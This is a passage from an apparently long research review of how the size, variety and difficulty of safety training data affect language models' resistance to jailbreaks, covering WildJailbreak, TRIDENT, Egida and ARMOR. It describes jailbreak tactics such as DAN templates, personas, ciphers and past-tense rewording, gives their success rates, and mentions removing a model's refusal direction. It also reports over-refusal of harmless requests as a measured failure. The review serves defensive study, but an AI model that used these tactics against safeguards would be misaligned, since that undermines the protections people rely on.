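| GPTFuzzer (second judge) | Yes | 25% | 4% |
| TAP (Llama Guard) | No | 26% | 14% |
| ReNeLLM (Llama Guard) | No | 26% | 15% |

Only 779 of the extra examples, harmful and harmless together, came from GPTFuzzer, yet that attack's success rate fell by more than four fifths. A few hundred examples seem able to greatly reduce a specific weakness that remained after training on 63,000 others, although the PAIR and PAP examples may have helped.

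The improvement on TAP and ReNeLLM is better evidence of generalization, since neither method was in the training data, although both resemble PAIR and GPTFuzzer in revising their prompts according to how the target model responds. The full set is also 27% larger than the one without the added attacks, so the experiment changed size and variety together. A fairer test would have kept the size constant by removing 17,000 WildJailbreak examples when adding the new ones.

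### Dataset size across 1,449 training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to fix ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They proposed 1,601 training methods, each limited to about half an hour on one GPU. Each method's score measured how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's results and perfect results on several safety benchmarks.

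The researchers could recover the size of the training set for 1,449 methods and compared it with the score. For seven of the ten failures, jailbreaks among them, there was almost no relationship, with rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11. The other three had positive correlations:

- For power seeking the correlation was 0.64. The lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 530.
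- For hallucination it was 0.66, but the corresponding averages were 2,730 and 2,845, so the difference in size was trivial.
- For reward hacking it was 0.44, based on only 34 methods with very uncertain averages.

As Chen and colleagues point out, these correlations don't show that adding data to a given method is useless. Better methods also differed in their training objectives, filtering and settings. The agents could read one another's code and tended to settle on similar amounts of data for each failure, with medians from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. A correlation is hard to detect when nearly all the methods for a failure use similar amounts. The time limit also discouraged very large sets. The scores came from the benchmarks on which the agents were trying to improve, so the correlations don't show how size affects performance on the separate benchmark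 that the researchers kept hidden.

In the same work, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best dataset had about 2,400 examples. On an automated audit of all ten failures, the corrected model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already been trained on some alignment data. The agent also tried more than 50 solutions against the same audit before arriving at this one, so the count of 2,400 examples leaves out what it learned from the failed attempts.

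Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made this model refuse harmless requests more often. In a similar run on another model, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on a combined measure of improvement across ten types of harm, but it over-refused. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. Much of the apparent improvement from a small dataset can therefore come from extra refusal.

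### What a small dose changes

The model can probably already recognize most openly harmful requests after pretraining, and the safety examples seem mainly to train it to refuse them, since a few hundred examples are unlikely to contain enough information to define harm from scratch. Researchers call this elicitation because the training brings out an existing ability.

Bianchi and colleagues found some direct evidence that a model trained without safety data could already make reasonable judgements when asked for them, but didn't apply them to instructions. When they asked their models whether they agreed with hateful or controversial claims, even this model gave safe answers. But it complied when they told it to argue for the same claims.

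Later studies mostly began with models that had already learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 97% of direct requests before any ReSA training, and the small Qwen model in the preference experiment complied with only 6% of them. Neither study could therefore measure how many examples a model needs to learn to refuse. A full count would also include the safety examples from the models' earlier training, but the developers who added the new examples didn't know how many there were.

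Elicitation would also explain why a small amount of safety data can restore safety that other training has weakened. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that, after training on harmless reasoning problems, reason their way into answering harmful requests. The training makes them more compliant, and their own reasoning then leads them to perceive the request as less harmful. A minimal amount of safety reasoning data effectively mitigated the problem without harming reasoning ability. So little data is more likely to be enough if the model only has to start using what it already knows about harm than if it has to relearn it.

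Refusal that is easy to elicit may also be easily lost in later training. After applying DPO to their three models, Guan and colleagues trained them on 20,000 ordinary instructions that were not meant to undo the safety training. The average success rate of a well-known role-play jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, compared with a rise from 41.1% to 73.5% in the models without DPO. The jailbreak still succeeded less often on average in the models with DPO, but in the two Qwen models this advantage shrank by almost half in percentage points. For the 14B Qwen model, the success rate after ordinary training was 87% with DPO and 96% without it.

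The effect of small datasets on disguised requests is less clear. The STAR-1 result on WildJailbreak suggests that a thousand examples can help a great deal, perhaps because reasoning about a policy helps the model recognize harmful requests despite the disguise. But all 1,000 training prompts are harmful, and the over-refusal test used XSTest, whose questions are short and undisguised. A model that had learned to refuse long, elaborate prompts would also do well on the harmful WildJailbreak requests. Testing the STAR-1 model on harmless prompts in the same elaborate style would distinguish the two explanations.

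Some evidence suggests that small sets of safety examples generalize across types of harm. Guan and colleagues trained models on 787 pairs about cybercrime, or 1,500 about physical harm or toxic language, and found that DPO transferred better to other types of harm than the other methods they tried. They used the same jailbreak in every test. They also didn't vary the number of pairs, so the result doesn't show whether more examples about cybercrime would improve safety on physical harm.

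The experiments also left other important combinations untested. The one series that began with models without safety training included no jailbreaks, and the series that included jailbreaks didn't test adaptive attacks on the models trained on the smallest sets. A developer can reasonably expect several hundred good examples to make a model refuse direct harmful requests if it already recognizes them as harmful. These experiments don't show how many examples are needed for a new type of harm or for an attacker who keeps trying.

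## WildJailbreak and training on a large synthetic corpus of attacks

Developers need examples of jailbreaks to train a model to resist them, and very few were public before 2024. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues collected the tricks that ordinary users had tried on chatbots and had language models apply them to tens of thousands of new requests. This produced WildJailbreak, a corpus of 262,000 training examples, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with the code and two trained models.

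### Mining tactics from chat logs

The method, WildTeaming, starts with two public logs of conversations between people and chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Jiang and colleagues took the one-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, an open model with light safety training, and kept the prompts whose answers Llama Guard classified as harmful. This step was meant to remove direct requests, and it left about 16,850 prompts.

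The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. For every prompt in the collection, GPT-4 then wrote out the underlying request, marked the passages that used a known tactic, and defined any tactic that wasn't on the list. This produced 105,438 tactic instances, or about six per prompt. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers grouped the definitions by similarity of meaning, which left 5,688 types. Some were new to the research literature, such as putting a content warning before the request or presenting the harm as a joke.

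The total of 5,688 types depends on how similar two definitions must be to be treated as one, just as the Good–Turing estimate depends on what counts as a new failure. The total is also probably incomplete. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 types and WildChat 3,903, which add up to 6,429, so the two logs seem to share only about 740. With so little overlap, a third log would probably add many more.

Jiang and colleagues ran the same analysis on samples of earlier data, including Do Anything Now (DAN), a collection of jailbreak templates written by users, and two public safety training sets, HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF.

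| Source | Prompts analysed | Tactics per prompt | Distinct types |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two chat logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| DAN templates | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| PAIR attacks | 400 | 4.64 | 162 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |
| Bianchi and colleagues' questions | 500 | 1.82 | 66 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 2.07 | 84 |

Comparing 5,688 types with 66 exaggerates the difference, because the researchers analysed over 30 times as many prompts from the logs as from HH-RLHF, and had kept only the log prompts that got past a safety-trained model. But the DAN sample is only a third larger than the HH-RLHF sample and has nearly eight times as many types, so the earlier training sets still appear to have contained little disguise.

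### Turning tactics into attacks

To make an attack, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and instructs a language model to rewrite a harmful request using them. One classifier then discards prompts that have drifted from the original request, and another discards prompts that are no longer harmful.

Jiang and colleagues first tested WildTeaming as a method of attack, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Against GPT-4, it found a working prompt for 79.9% of requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%, but it was better at finding several different working prompts for the same request. This was measured as the share of requests for which a method found at least i distinct working prompts in 30 tries, averaged over i = 1 to 5. WildTeaming scored 60.1% on GPT-4 and PAIR scored 44.9%. The two filters helped only a little. On the older open model Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming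 scored 83.4% on the same measure without them and 86.8% with both.

### The four parts of the corpus

| Part | Examples | What it is meant to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | 50,050 | Refuse openly harmful requests |
| Direct harmless | 50,050 | Answer questions that only sound harmful |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | Refuse harmful requests despite the disguise |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | Answer harmless requests that look like jailbreaks |

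GPT-4 wrote the direct harmful requests from 13 categories of risk, with five hand-picked examples for each. The researchers removed near-duplicates and requests that their classifier labeled harmless. GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, with instructions to explain the problem and suggest a legitimate alternative where possible. GPT-4 also wrote the direct harmless requests. Some use alarming words innocently, such as asking how to exterminate pests at home, and others ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

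For the disguised harmful part, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8×7B rewrote the direct harmful requests, using two to seven tactics for each request. Each rewritten prompt has the same refusal as the original, written by GPT-3.5. The disguised harmless part was made the same way from the harmless requests, with helpful answers from GPT-3.5.

The corpus draws on only the 500 most common types of tactic, less than a tenth of those the researchers found. The models also sometimes left out a tactic that didn't suit the request. Some labels are probably wrong, since the harm classifier agreed with people's judgements on 90% of direct prompts but only 81% of disguised ones. The error rate in the corpus may be lower, because each disguised prompt started from a request of known type.

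### When disguise becomes the sign of harm

To test the corpus, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 from each of the corpus's four parts. They had first removed refusals from the general instruction data because some responses began by refusing and then complied. They then repeated the training without some of the parts.

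The first three columns of figures below show attack success rates on direct requests from HarmBench, DAN templates filled with HarmBench requests, and the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set. The last column shows the share of that test set's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| WildJailbreak parts used | Direct requests | DAN templates | Disguised requests | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
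|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Both disguised parts | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Direct harmful | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Both direct parts | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |

The model trained only on disguised harmful requests refused nearly all such requests in the test, but it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in the same style. Every jailbreak-like prompt in its safety data was harmful, so refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak fitted that data perfectly. Adding harmless prompts with the same tactics made this rule wrong for half of the disguised examples. The model trained with these added prompts refused only 2.8% of harmless prompts, and the attack success rate on harmful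 ones rose by 1.5 percentage points.

When Jiang and colleagues added the disguised harmless prompts, the model also became safer against a different kind of attack, the DAN templates, whose success rate fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to answer some disguised prompts could no longer rely on the style of WildJailbreak's prompts and had to judge the request itself, which also works on templates in another style. The addition also made the safety set larger, which could explain some of the gain. But in a separate series with fewer general instructions, just 10,000 disguised examples, about half of them harmless, brought the rate down to 26.3%.

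The direct harmless part made much less difference. The model trained only on direct harmful requests refused 10.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest (26 questions). Adding the direct harmless part lowered this to 6.4% (16 questions), and the model trained without any WildJailbreak data refused 8.4%. Bianchi and colleagues saw far more over-refusal from a much smaller amount of harmful data, and it isn't clear why the results differ so much. The two studies used different pretrained models, refusals and general instructions.

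Jiang and colleagues conclude that all four parts are indispensable. Their results support this for the disguised harmless prompts, but less strongly for the direct harmless ones. Every reduced version left out at least two parts, so the effect of removing only the direct harmless prompts was not tested.

### From 2,000 to 60,000 examples

In the separate series, the researchers mixed between 2,000 and 60,000 WildJailbreak examples, drawn evenly from the four parts, into 150,000 general instructions.

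| WildJailbreak examples | Direct requests | DAN templates | Disguised requests | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 74.7% | 72.5% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 33.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.4% | 23.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 40,000 | 4.4% | 12.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

The first 2,000 examples account for most of the improvement, as in the experiments with small doses. The exception is the DAN templates, whose success rate kept falling, by more than half, between 2,000 and 40,000 examples and then levelled off. The model trained on 200,000 examples and twice as many general instructions still gave harmful answers to 14.0% of the DAN prompts.

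This series comes close to varying the number of examples while holding the variety of tactics fixed. The 2,000-example set has about 500 disguised harmful prompts. Each uses two to seven tactics, for a total of about 2,250 draws from 500 types, enough to include nearly all the types if the sampling was even. The larger sets therefore added new requests and new combinations of tactics, but hardly any new tactics. Those additions helped against the DAN templates up to about 40,000 examples. Results then stopped improving, which may be because the templates that still worked depend on something outside the 500 types, although nobody tested this.

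Over-refusal fell as the dataset grew, the reverse of what Bianchi and colleagues found. Half of every WildJailbreak sample is harmless, so a larger sample also contains more examples of requests the model should answer. Small differences in the table may be noise. For instance, the model trained on 4,000 examples gave harmful answers to disguised requests more often than the one trained on 2,000 (11.1% against 9.5%).

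The improvement was uneven across types of harm. With the full 200,000 examples, the attack success rate on HarmBench's requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs fell from 54.8% to zero. On cybercrime it fell from 76.9% to 17.3%, and on copyright only from 33.8% to 20.0%. The published list of training categories includes copyright but has no separate entry for weapons or hacking. The illegal activities category may have included such requests. Even so, whether the list named a type of harm was a poor guide to how well the model handled it.

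### Transfer between direct and disguised requests

Jiang and colleagues also ran the series with only direct examples and with only disguised ones, which allows a comparison at equal size. In each case, half the examples were harmless.

| 60,000 examples of | Direct requests | DAN templates | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts only | 0.6% | 46.3% | 57.0% |
| Disguised prompts only | 15.7% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
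| All four parts | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% |

Training on disguised prompts improved safety on direct requests much more than training on direct prompts improved safety on disguised ones. The first reduced harmful answers from 69.2% to 15.7%, and the second only from 72.5% to 57.0%. This may be because a model that has learned to find a request inside an elaborate story can usually recognize the same request on its own. The transfer to direct requests was still incomplete, since a plainly worded request is an unfamiliar format to a model whose safety examples were all elaborate.

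Including disguised examples in training protected against disguised requests far better than adding more direct examples. Increasing the number of direct examples from 2,000 to 60,000 lowered the success rate of disguised requests only from 64.0% to 57.0%. With 2,000 examples that mixed direct and disguised requests, the rate was 9.5%.

*Self-Jailbreaking* provides similar evidence for reasoning models. Models that learned safety reasoning from a small set of direct harmful prompts were less well protected against WildJailbreak than against simpler attacks, and training on the entire safety dataset gave a similar result. The paper concluded that the training needed adversarial prompts.

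### The cost to general ability

The 200,000 safety examples had little effect on general ability. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 49.5% to 49.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation out of ten, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. Scores fell slightly on grade-school mathematics (35.0% to 33.0%), a set of hard reasoning tasks (45.0% to 42.4%) and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions (50.8% to 48.2%). Scores on these tests also varied by two or three points, with no clear trend, between runs with different amounts of safety data, so the declines may be noise.

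*Tulu 3* (2024), a later paper also from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a similar result for a stronger model. Removing all the safety data from the fine-tuning mix for an 8B model lowered its average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, while its MMLU score went from 62.1 to 62.0 and its grade-school mathematics score from 76.2 to 76.9.

### How far the tests were held out

The fall from 71.0% to 1.7% on disguised requests, the most striking result in *WildTeaming at Scale*, comes from the test closest to the training data, which Jiang and colleagues call "in-distribution". They made the 2,000 harmful test prompts with WildTeaming too, using one to five tactics from the same 500 types. The underlying requests come from HarmBench and don't overlap with the training requests, and the researchers replaced common openings with synonyms. The model therefore faced new requests and new wording,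 but the types of tactics and the tool that generated the prompts were the same as in training.

A model could do well on such a test by learning patterns in the generator's output. The phrase "I want you" occurs 9,141 times in the disguised harmful training prompts and 3,424 times in the disguised harmless ones, although the two sets are almost the same size. If the test prompts have the same imbalance, the phrase would help a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without judging the request itself.

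The starting figure of 71.0% is also higher than it would be for a random sample of these attacks, because the researchers selected, from about 12,000 candidates, prompts that had worked against at least one of several weak models. One of those models was probably closely related to the model they later trained.

XSTest is not fully independent either, because the direct harmless part of the corpus was based on its categories. The DAN templates are a better test of generalization, because people wrote them without using WildTeaming. After training, they succeeded 14.0% of the time, eight times the rate on the in-distribution test. The chat logs may still contain similar templates, so the tactics may not be new to the model. None of the tests involved revising prompts in response to the trained model, as a determined attacker would.

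One comparison on the DAN templates favours breadth. Training on prompts from the DAN collection lowered their success rate from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests was still 68.3%. Training on WildJailbreak, without the DAN collection, produced lower rates on both. Tactic variety may not be the only reason, because the two sets also differ in size and response quality. Jiang and colleagues suspect that response quality explains the poor results of HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, whose "preferred" answers may have been chosen only because the alternative was worse. Training on Safe-RLHF raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests from 59.1% to 77.4%.

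*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much familiarity with attacks helps, though only for classifiers that detect jailbreaks. It concerns WildGuardMix, a training set that shares a source with WildJailbreak. The paper selects 412 WildJailbreak test prompts that have little wording in common with WildGuardMix and use tactics missing from it. Four detectors scored 2.7 to 4.1 points lower on these prompts than on the full test. The drop is small, but a detector only has to label a prompt, and these prompts still came from WildTeaming.

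### Use since 2024

In 2024, the disguised test prompts succeeded between 29.5% and 38.6% of the time against four versions of GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced the models tested that year, but the corpus has remained in use. The Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix took 50,000 of its 939,344 prompts from the corpus, or about 5%. Its developers first removed the 0.7% of the corpus that shared runs of eight tokens with their safety tests. This check catches copied text, but not new prompts built from the same tactics. The developers kept some tests of other skills unseen during development, but no safety tests.

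The 18-point drop after the safety data was removed can't be attributed to WildJailbreak alone, because WildGuardMix and a third set, CoCoNot, were removed at the same time. The data may mainly affect behaviour on its own kind of prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that when Tülu 3's safety data was replaced, the change in which attacks succeeded was almost entirely on WildJailbreak prompts, not on human-written jailbreaks.

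*ReSI* (2026) draws its safety training data from WildJailbreak and labels the WildJailbreak test set "in-distribution safety", while *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses 250 of the same test prompts to measure robustness to out-of-distribution jailbreaks. Both labels can be right, because whether the prompts are in-distribution depends on what each model trained on. Two models' WildJailbreak scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing whether either model trained on the corpus, or on a mix such as Tülu 3's that contains part of it.

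The responses matter as well as the prompts. Cao and colleagues got better average results from fewer WildJailbreak prompts after rewriting the responses, and results from the Olmo 3 models also suggest this. For the 7B reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used 41,100 WildJailbreak prompts, 1.8% of the fine-tuning data, and had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers for them. After this fine-tuning, the model averaged 65.8% on their safety tests.

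A second round of fine-tuning trained the same model on responses without reasoning. The safety prompts came from the same three datasets, including 49,965 from WildJailbreak. The average rose to 89.5%. This round also gave the model more safety training, so the new responses may explain only part of the gain.

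## Experiments that change the variety and difficulty of examples

Making a safety dataset more varied usually changes it in other ways too. For instance, when Cao and colleagues added three kinds of jailbreak to their training data, they also made the dataset 27% larger. Experimenters can attribute an improvement to variety only if the training sets they compare are the same size and use the same style of response.

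Experiments need to control for response style as carefully as for dataset size, because style can make a model safer even when the prompts stay the same. In the STAR-1 experiments, deleting the reasoning from 1,000 responses lowered a 7B model's average safety score by 14 points with no change to the prompts. The opening words of refusals can also matter. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activations, and someone who can edit the model can suppress refusals by removing that direction. In a small OLMo 2 model, Labunets (2026), *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, linked this weakness to training on refusals that all begin the same way. Training on more varied openings made refusals harder to remove. A dataset assembled from many sources may contain many styles of refusal, so a model trained on it could be more robust for that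 reason alone.

### Wording, intent and tactic

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate three kinds of variety: wording, malicious intent (the type of harm the user wants) and jailbreak tactic. They started with 14 categories of harm and had an uncensored language model invent scenarios for each, then characters for the scenarios, then further characters connected to those. The model then wrote harmful requests in each character's voice, producing a set of 26,311 requests called TRIDENT-Core. For a second set, TRIDENT-Edge, they disguised the requests using one of six jailbreak methods, including ciphers, translation into less common languages, and rewriting in the past tense. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe responses.

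One experiment compared a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 3,000 examples from TRIDENT-Edge with copies trained on 3,000 examples from each of six older datasets. The response style was not the same across all the datasets. Four of the older ones had no responses, so the researchers generated them in the same way as for TRIDENT-Edge, while HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF kept their original responses. On a set of requests disguised with a persona, attacks succeeded 44% of the time with no safety training, 46% after training on HH-RLHF, and 19% after training on ATTAQ, one of the four datasets with generated responses. HH-RLHF has more varied wording than ATTAQ on six of the paper's seven measures, so its responses are a likelier cause of the poor result than a lack of variety.

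WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because its prompts were also paired with the new responses. TRIDENT-Edge did better than WildJailbreak on HarmBench (2% attack success versus 9%) but slightly worse on StrongREJECT (9% versus 7%) and a set of Chinese requests (8% versus 6%). These rates count only responses that GPT-4o-mini gave the maximum harm score of 5, so a response scoring 4 counts as a failed attack.

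Wu and colleagues then reduced one kind of variety at a time. To reduce variety of wording, they either rewrote the TRIDENT-Core requests in simpler vocabulary or selected requests that resembled one another. Each set had 3,000 examples. Averaged over seven tests, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against models trained on either reduced set, 12% against the model trained on the original set, and 27% against the untrained model. Selecting similar requests probably narrowed the topics too, but the rewritten set kept the same intentions, so it gives fairly good evidence that wording matters.

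For intent, they compared training on two categories of harm with training on all 14, using only requests of similar length. The model trained on two categories became safer in all 14. Compared with the model trained on all 14, it did somewhat better on its own two categories and worse on the 12 it wasn't trained on.

The tactic experiment used three versions of the same underlying requests. The first put them all in the past tense, the second disguised them all with a method called ReNeLLM, and the third, taken from TRIDENT-Edge, used a mixture of six methods. The table shows attack success rates.

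| Test | No safety training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest's harmful requests, in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with a persona | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| Chinese requests | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| DAN templates | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

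The mixture did best or tied for best on every test. However, the largest gains over training on ReNeLLM alone came on past-tense and persona prompts, and the mixture included both. On the DAN templates and JailbreakV, two jailbreak collections from outside the project, the gain was only 5 or 6 points.

The first row is surprising because a model trained only on past-tense requests resisted past-tense attacks less well than one trained on a mixture that included them. Variety might explain this if it helped the model recognize the underlying request, but the two training sets also differed in difficulty. Wu and colleagues included a disguised request in TRIDENT-Edge only if it got past the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe no such filter for the single-method sets.

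Another result shows how much this filter matters. Against Mistral-7B, prompts made with each of the six methods succeeded between 25% and 48% of the time, while prompts from TRIDENT-Edge succeeded 83% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to combining diverse tactics. But each TRIDENT-Edge prompt uses only one of the six methods, so an unfiltered mixture could succeed at most 48% of the time. The extra success must come mostly from selecting prompts that had already worked on a similar model. The tactic experiment therefore shows the combined effect of variety and difficulty.

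### Egida and the case against variety

An experiment with tighter control over difficulty found little benefit from variety. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and labelled them with 27 topics. They put each request into 18 published attack styles and had a language model produce two more. The resulting dataset, Egida, contains 61,830 prompts.

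They used it to train four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families with DPO. For each model, they kept only the training prompts that had made it respond unsafely, and paired each unsafe response with a safe one from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small.

The training and test data shared no topics or attack styles. Models trained on topics such as cybercrime, violence and hate speech were tested on requests about weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health. The attack success rate fell by 10% to 30%. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. Training cost between $3 and $20 per model.

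The researchers then varied the number of topics in the training data from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve. More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. They concluded that variety helps but "is not fundamental".

This result weakens the case that TRIDENT-Edge's advantage came from its mixture of tactics, although the studies may disagree for other reasons. Developers had already safety-trained the Egida models, possibly on many topics and tactics, whereas Wu and colleagues started with a model that had little resistance to harmful requests. Many Egida requests could also have several topic labels, so a set built around one topic may have included others.

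In Egida, variety in attack styles may matter more than variety in topics. Attack success differed only a little between test topics but considerably between attack styles. The most effective styles also depended on the model, even within one family. A developer therefore has more to gain from finding the right missing style than the right missing topic, and can't simply copy the list of styles from another model.

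Some of the improvement may have come from refusing more often. Llama-3.1-70B became the safest of the four models, but with about 4,000 training examples it refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. With 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused 35% of such prompts and 70% of a harder selection. The large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe prompts into this training, but the WildJailbreak experiments give good reason to doubt that advice. In those experiments, harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks nearly eliminated this kind of over-refusal.

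### Withheld tactics and their relatives

Removing a jailbreak tactic from the training data is a direct way to measure the value of covering it. *ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that reasons about jailbreaks before it answers. The model receives a library of known tactics with every prompt. It identifies the tactic that best matches the prompt, works out the underlying request, and checks that request against a safety policy. *ARMOR* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to do this using 15,000 harmful prompts, 10,000 harmless ones and 25,000 general instructions.

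They then retrained it without the examples labelled with any of three tactics: coded language, assigning the model a role, and hiding the request in an unusual format. The removed examples made up 20.7% of the tactic-based examples. The table shows how often attacks with each tactic succeeded. STAR-1 in the table is a Qwen model trained on the 1,000 reasoning examples described earlier, which did not come from ARMOR's library.

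| Withheld tactic | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | STAR-1 | ARMOR, tactic withheld | ARMOR, tactic included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded language | 38% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Assigned role | 29% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Unusual format | 44% | 14% | 4% | 0% |

ARMOR kept about 90% of its protection when trained without examples of the three tactics. The researchers didn't replace the removed examples, so the training set was smaller as well as less varied, which makes the result a little more impressive. When they added descriptions of the three tactics to the library, without further training, attack success fell to 1% or less.

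It is harder to judge how new these tactics were to the model. Some of the tactics left in the library are closely related to the withheld ones. For instance, an obfuscation method that nests one task inside another has a lot in common with hiding a request in an unusual format. The labels are also too coarse to guarantee that the three tactics were absent from the training data. Part of that data came from WildJailbreak, whose prompts were written with two to seven tactics each, but the researchers gave each prompt only one label. A prompt labelled as persuasion could easily have contained role-play as well, and it would have stayed in the training set.

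The attacks were also fairly weak, since STAR-1 resisted at least 86% of them without training on this library. But Adversarial Reasoning, an attack in which a program repeatedly revises its prompts against the target model, succeeded 88% of the time against STAR-1 and 8% of the time against the full version of ARMOR. The retrained version might also have done well, but the paper doesn't report testing it against this attack.

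Some of the protection came from the library rather than from training. Zhao and colleagues tried four published attacks that the library didn't describe. Without the library, the attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time; with it, they succeeded at most 1% of the time. A list of other tactics seems to help the model look for a hidden request even when none of them matches. Zhao and colleagues argue that all jailbreaks disguise a harmful intention and that ARMOR learned to detect the disguise. Their results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the three withheld tactics closely resembled those that remained. ARMOR also refused 14% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the original Qwen model, so it sometimes mistook harmless intentions for harmful ones.

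Egida's test styles were new to different degrees. DAN and all seven variants of an attack called FuzzLLM appeared only in the test data. But versions of another attack, ReNeLLM, appeared in both the training and test data. The training versions hid requests in Python or LaTeX, and the test version involved a teacher. Learning to recognize the first two would have helped a model recognize the third.

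### Which safety demonstrations to add

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, so developers often mix in a few safety examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which examples work best. They added small samples from the dataset that Bianchi and colleagues had built to 20,000 general instructions. They divided the safety examples into four types:

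- refusals of harmful requests
- safe responses that comply with a harmful request in some form
- refusals of harmless requests
- helpful responses to harmless requests

One experiment used 50 training examples of one type at a time and was repeated with ten random samples. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, with no loss of helpfulness. As expected, they did better than examples with harmless requests, which give the model nothing harmful to refuse. The more useful finding is that plain refusals also worked better than careful answers to harmful requests.

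The next experiment compared random samples with samples spread evenly over the categories of harm, and with evenly spread samples that contained only refusals of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates on disguised requests from SALAD-Bench, a public test. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples | Random | Spread over categories | Spread over categories, refusals only |
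|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Each row holds the size fixed, and the first two columns draw their responses from the same pool, so this is one of the cleaner tests of variety. Spreading the examples over categories lowered attack success by at most 4 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap even for that difference. Increasing a random sample from 50 to 250 lowered it by 36 points. These figures suggest that category diversity helps modestly, although Pham and colleagues conclude that it is crucial. The comparison may understate the value of diversity, because a random sample of 150 from a mixed pool already covers many categories. Leaving out whole categories, as the TRIDENT experiment does, is a stronger test.

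Most of these experiments used LLaMA 2 7B, apparently the pretrained version, which has little safety behavior to lose. They may therefore measure how well a model learns to refuse rather than how well it retains refusal behavior it already has. The method also helped two chat models that already had safety training. With 100 examples, evenly spread refusals lowered the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5.

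### Staging examples from easy to hard

Developers can change the difficulty of training through their choice of examples, for instance by searching repeatedly for prompts that make the model fail, or through the order in which the model sees them. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the effect of order in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*.

Their training data consisted of preference pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response. To measure a pair's difficulty, they had the untrained model answer the prompt, then used a separate program to measure how similar this answer was in meaning to each of the two responses:

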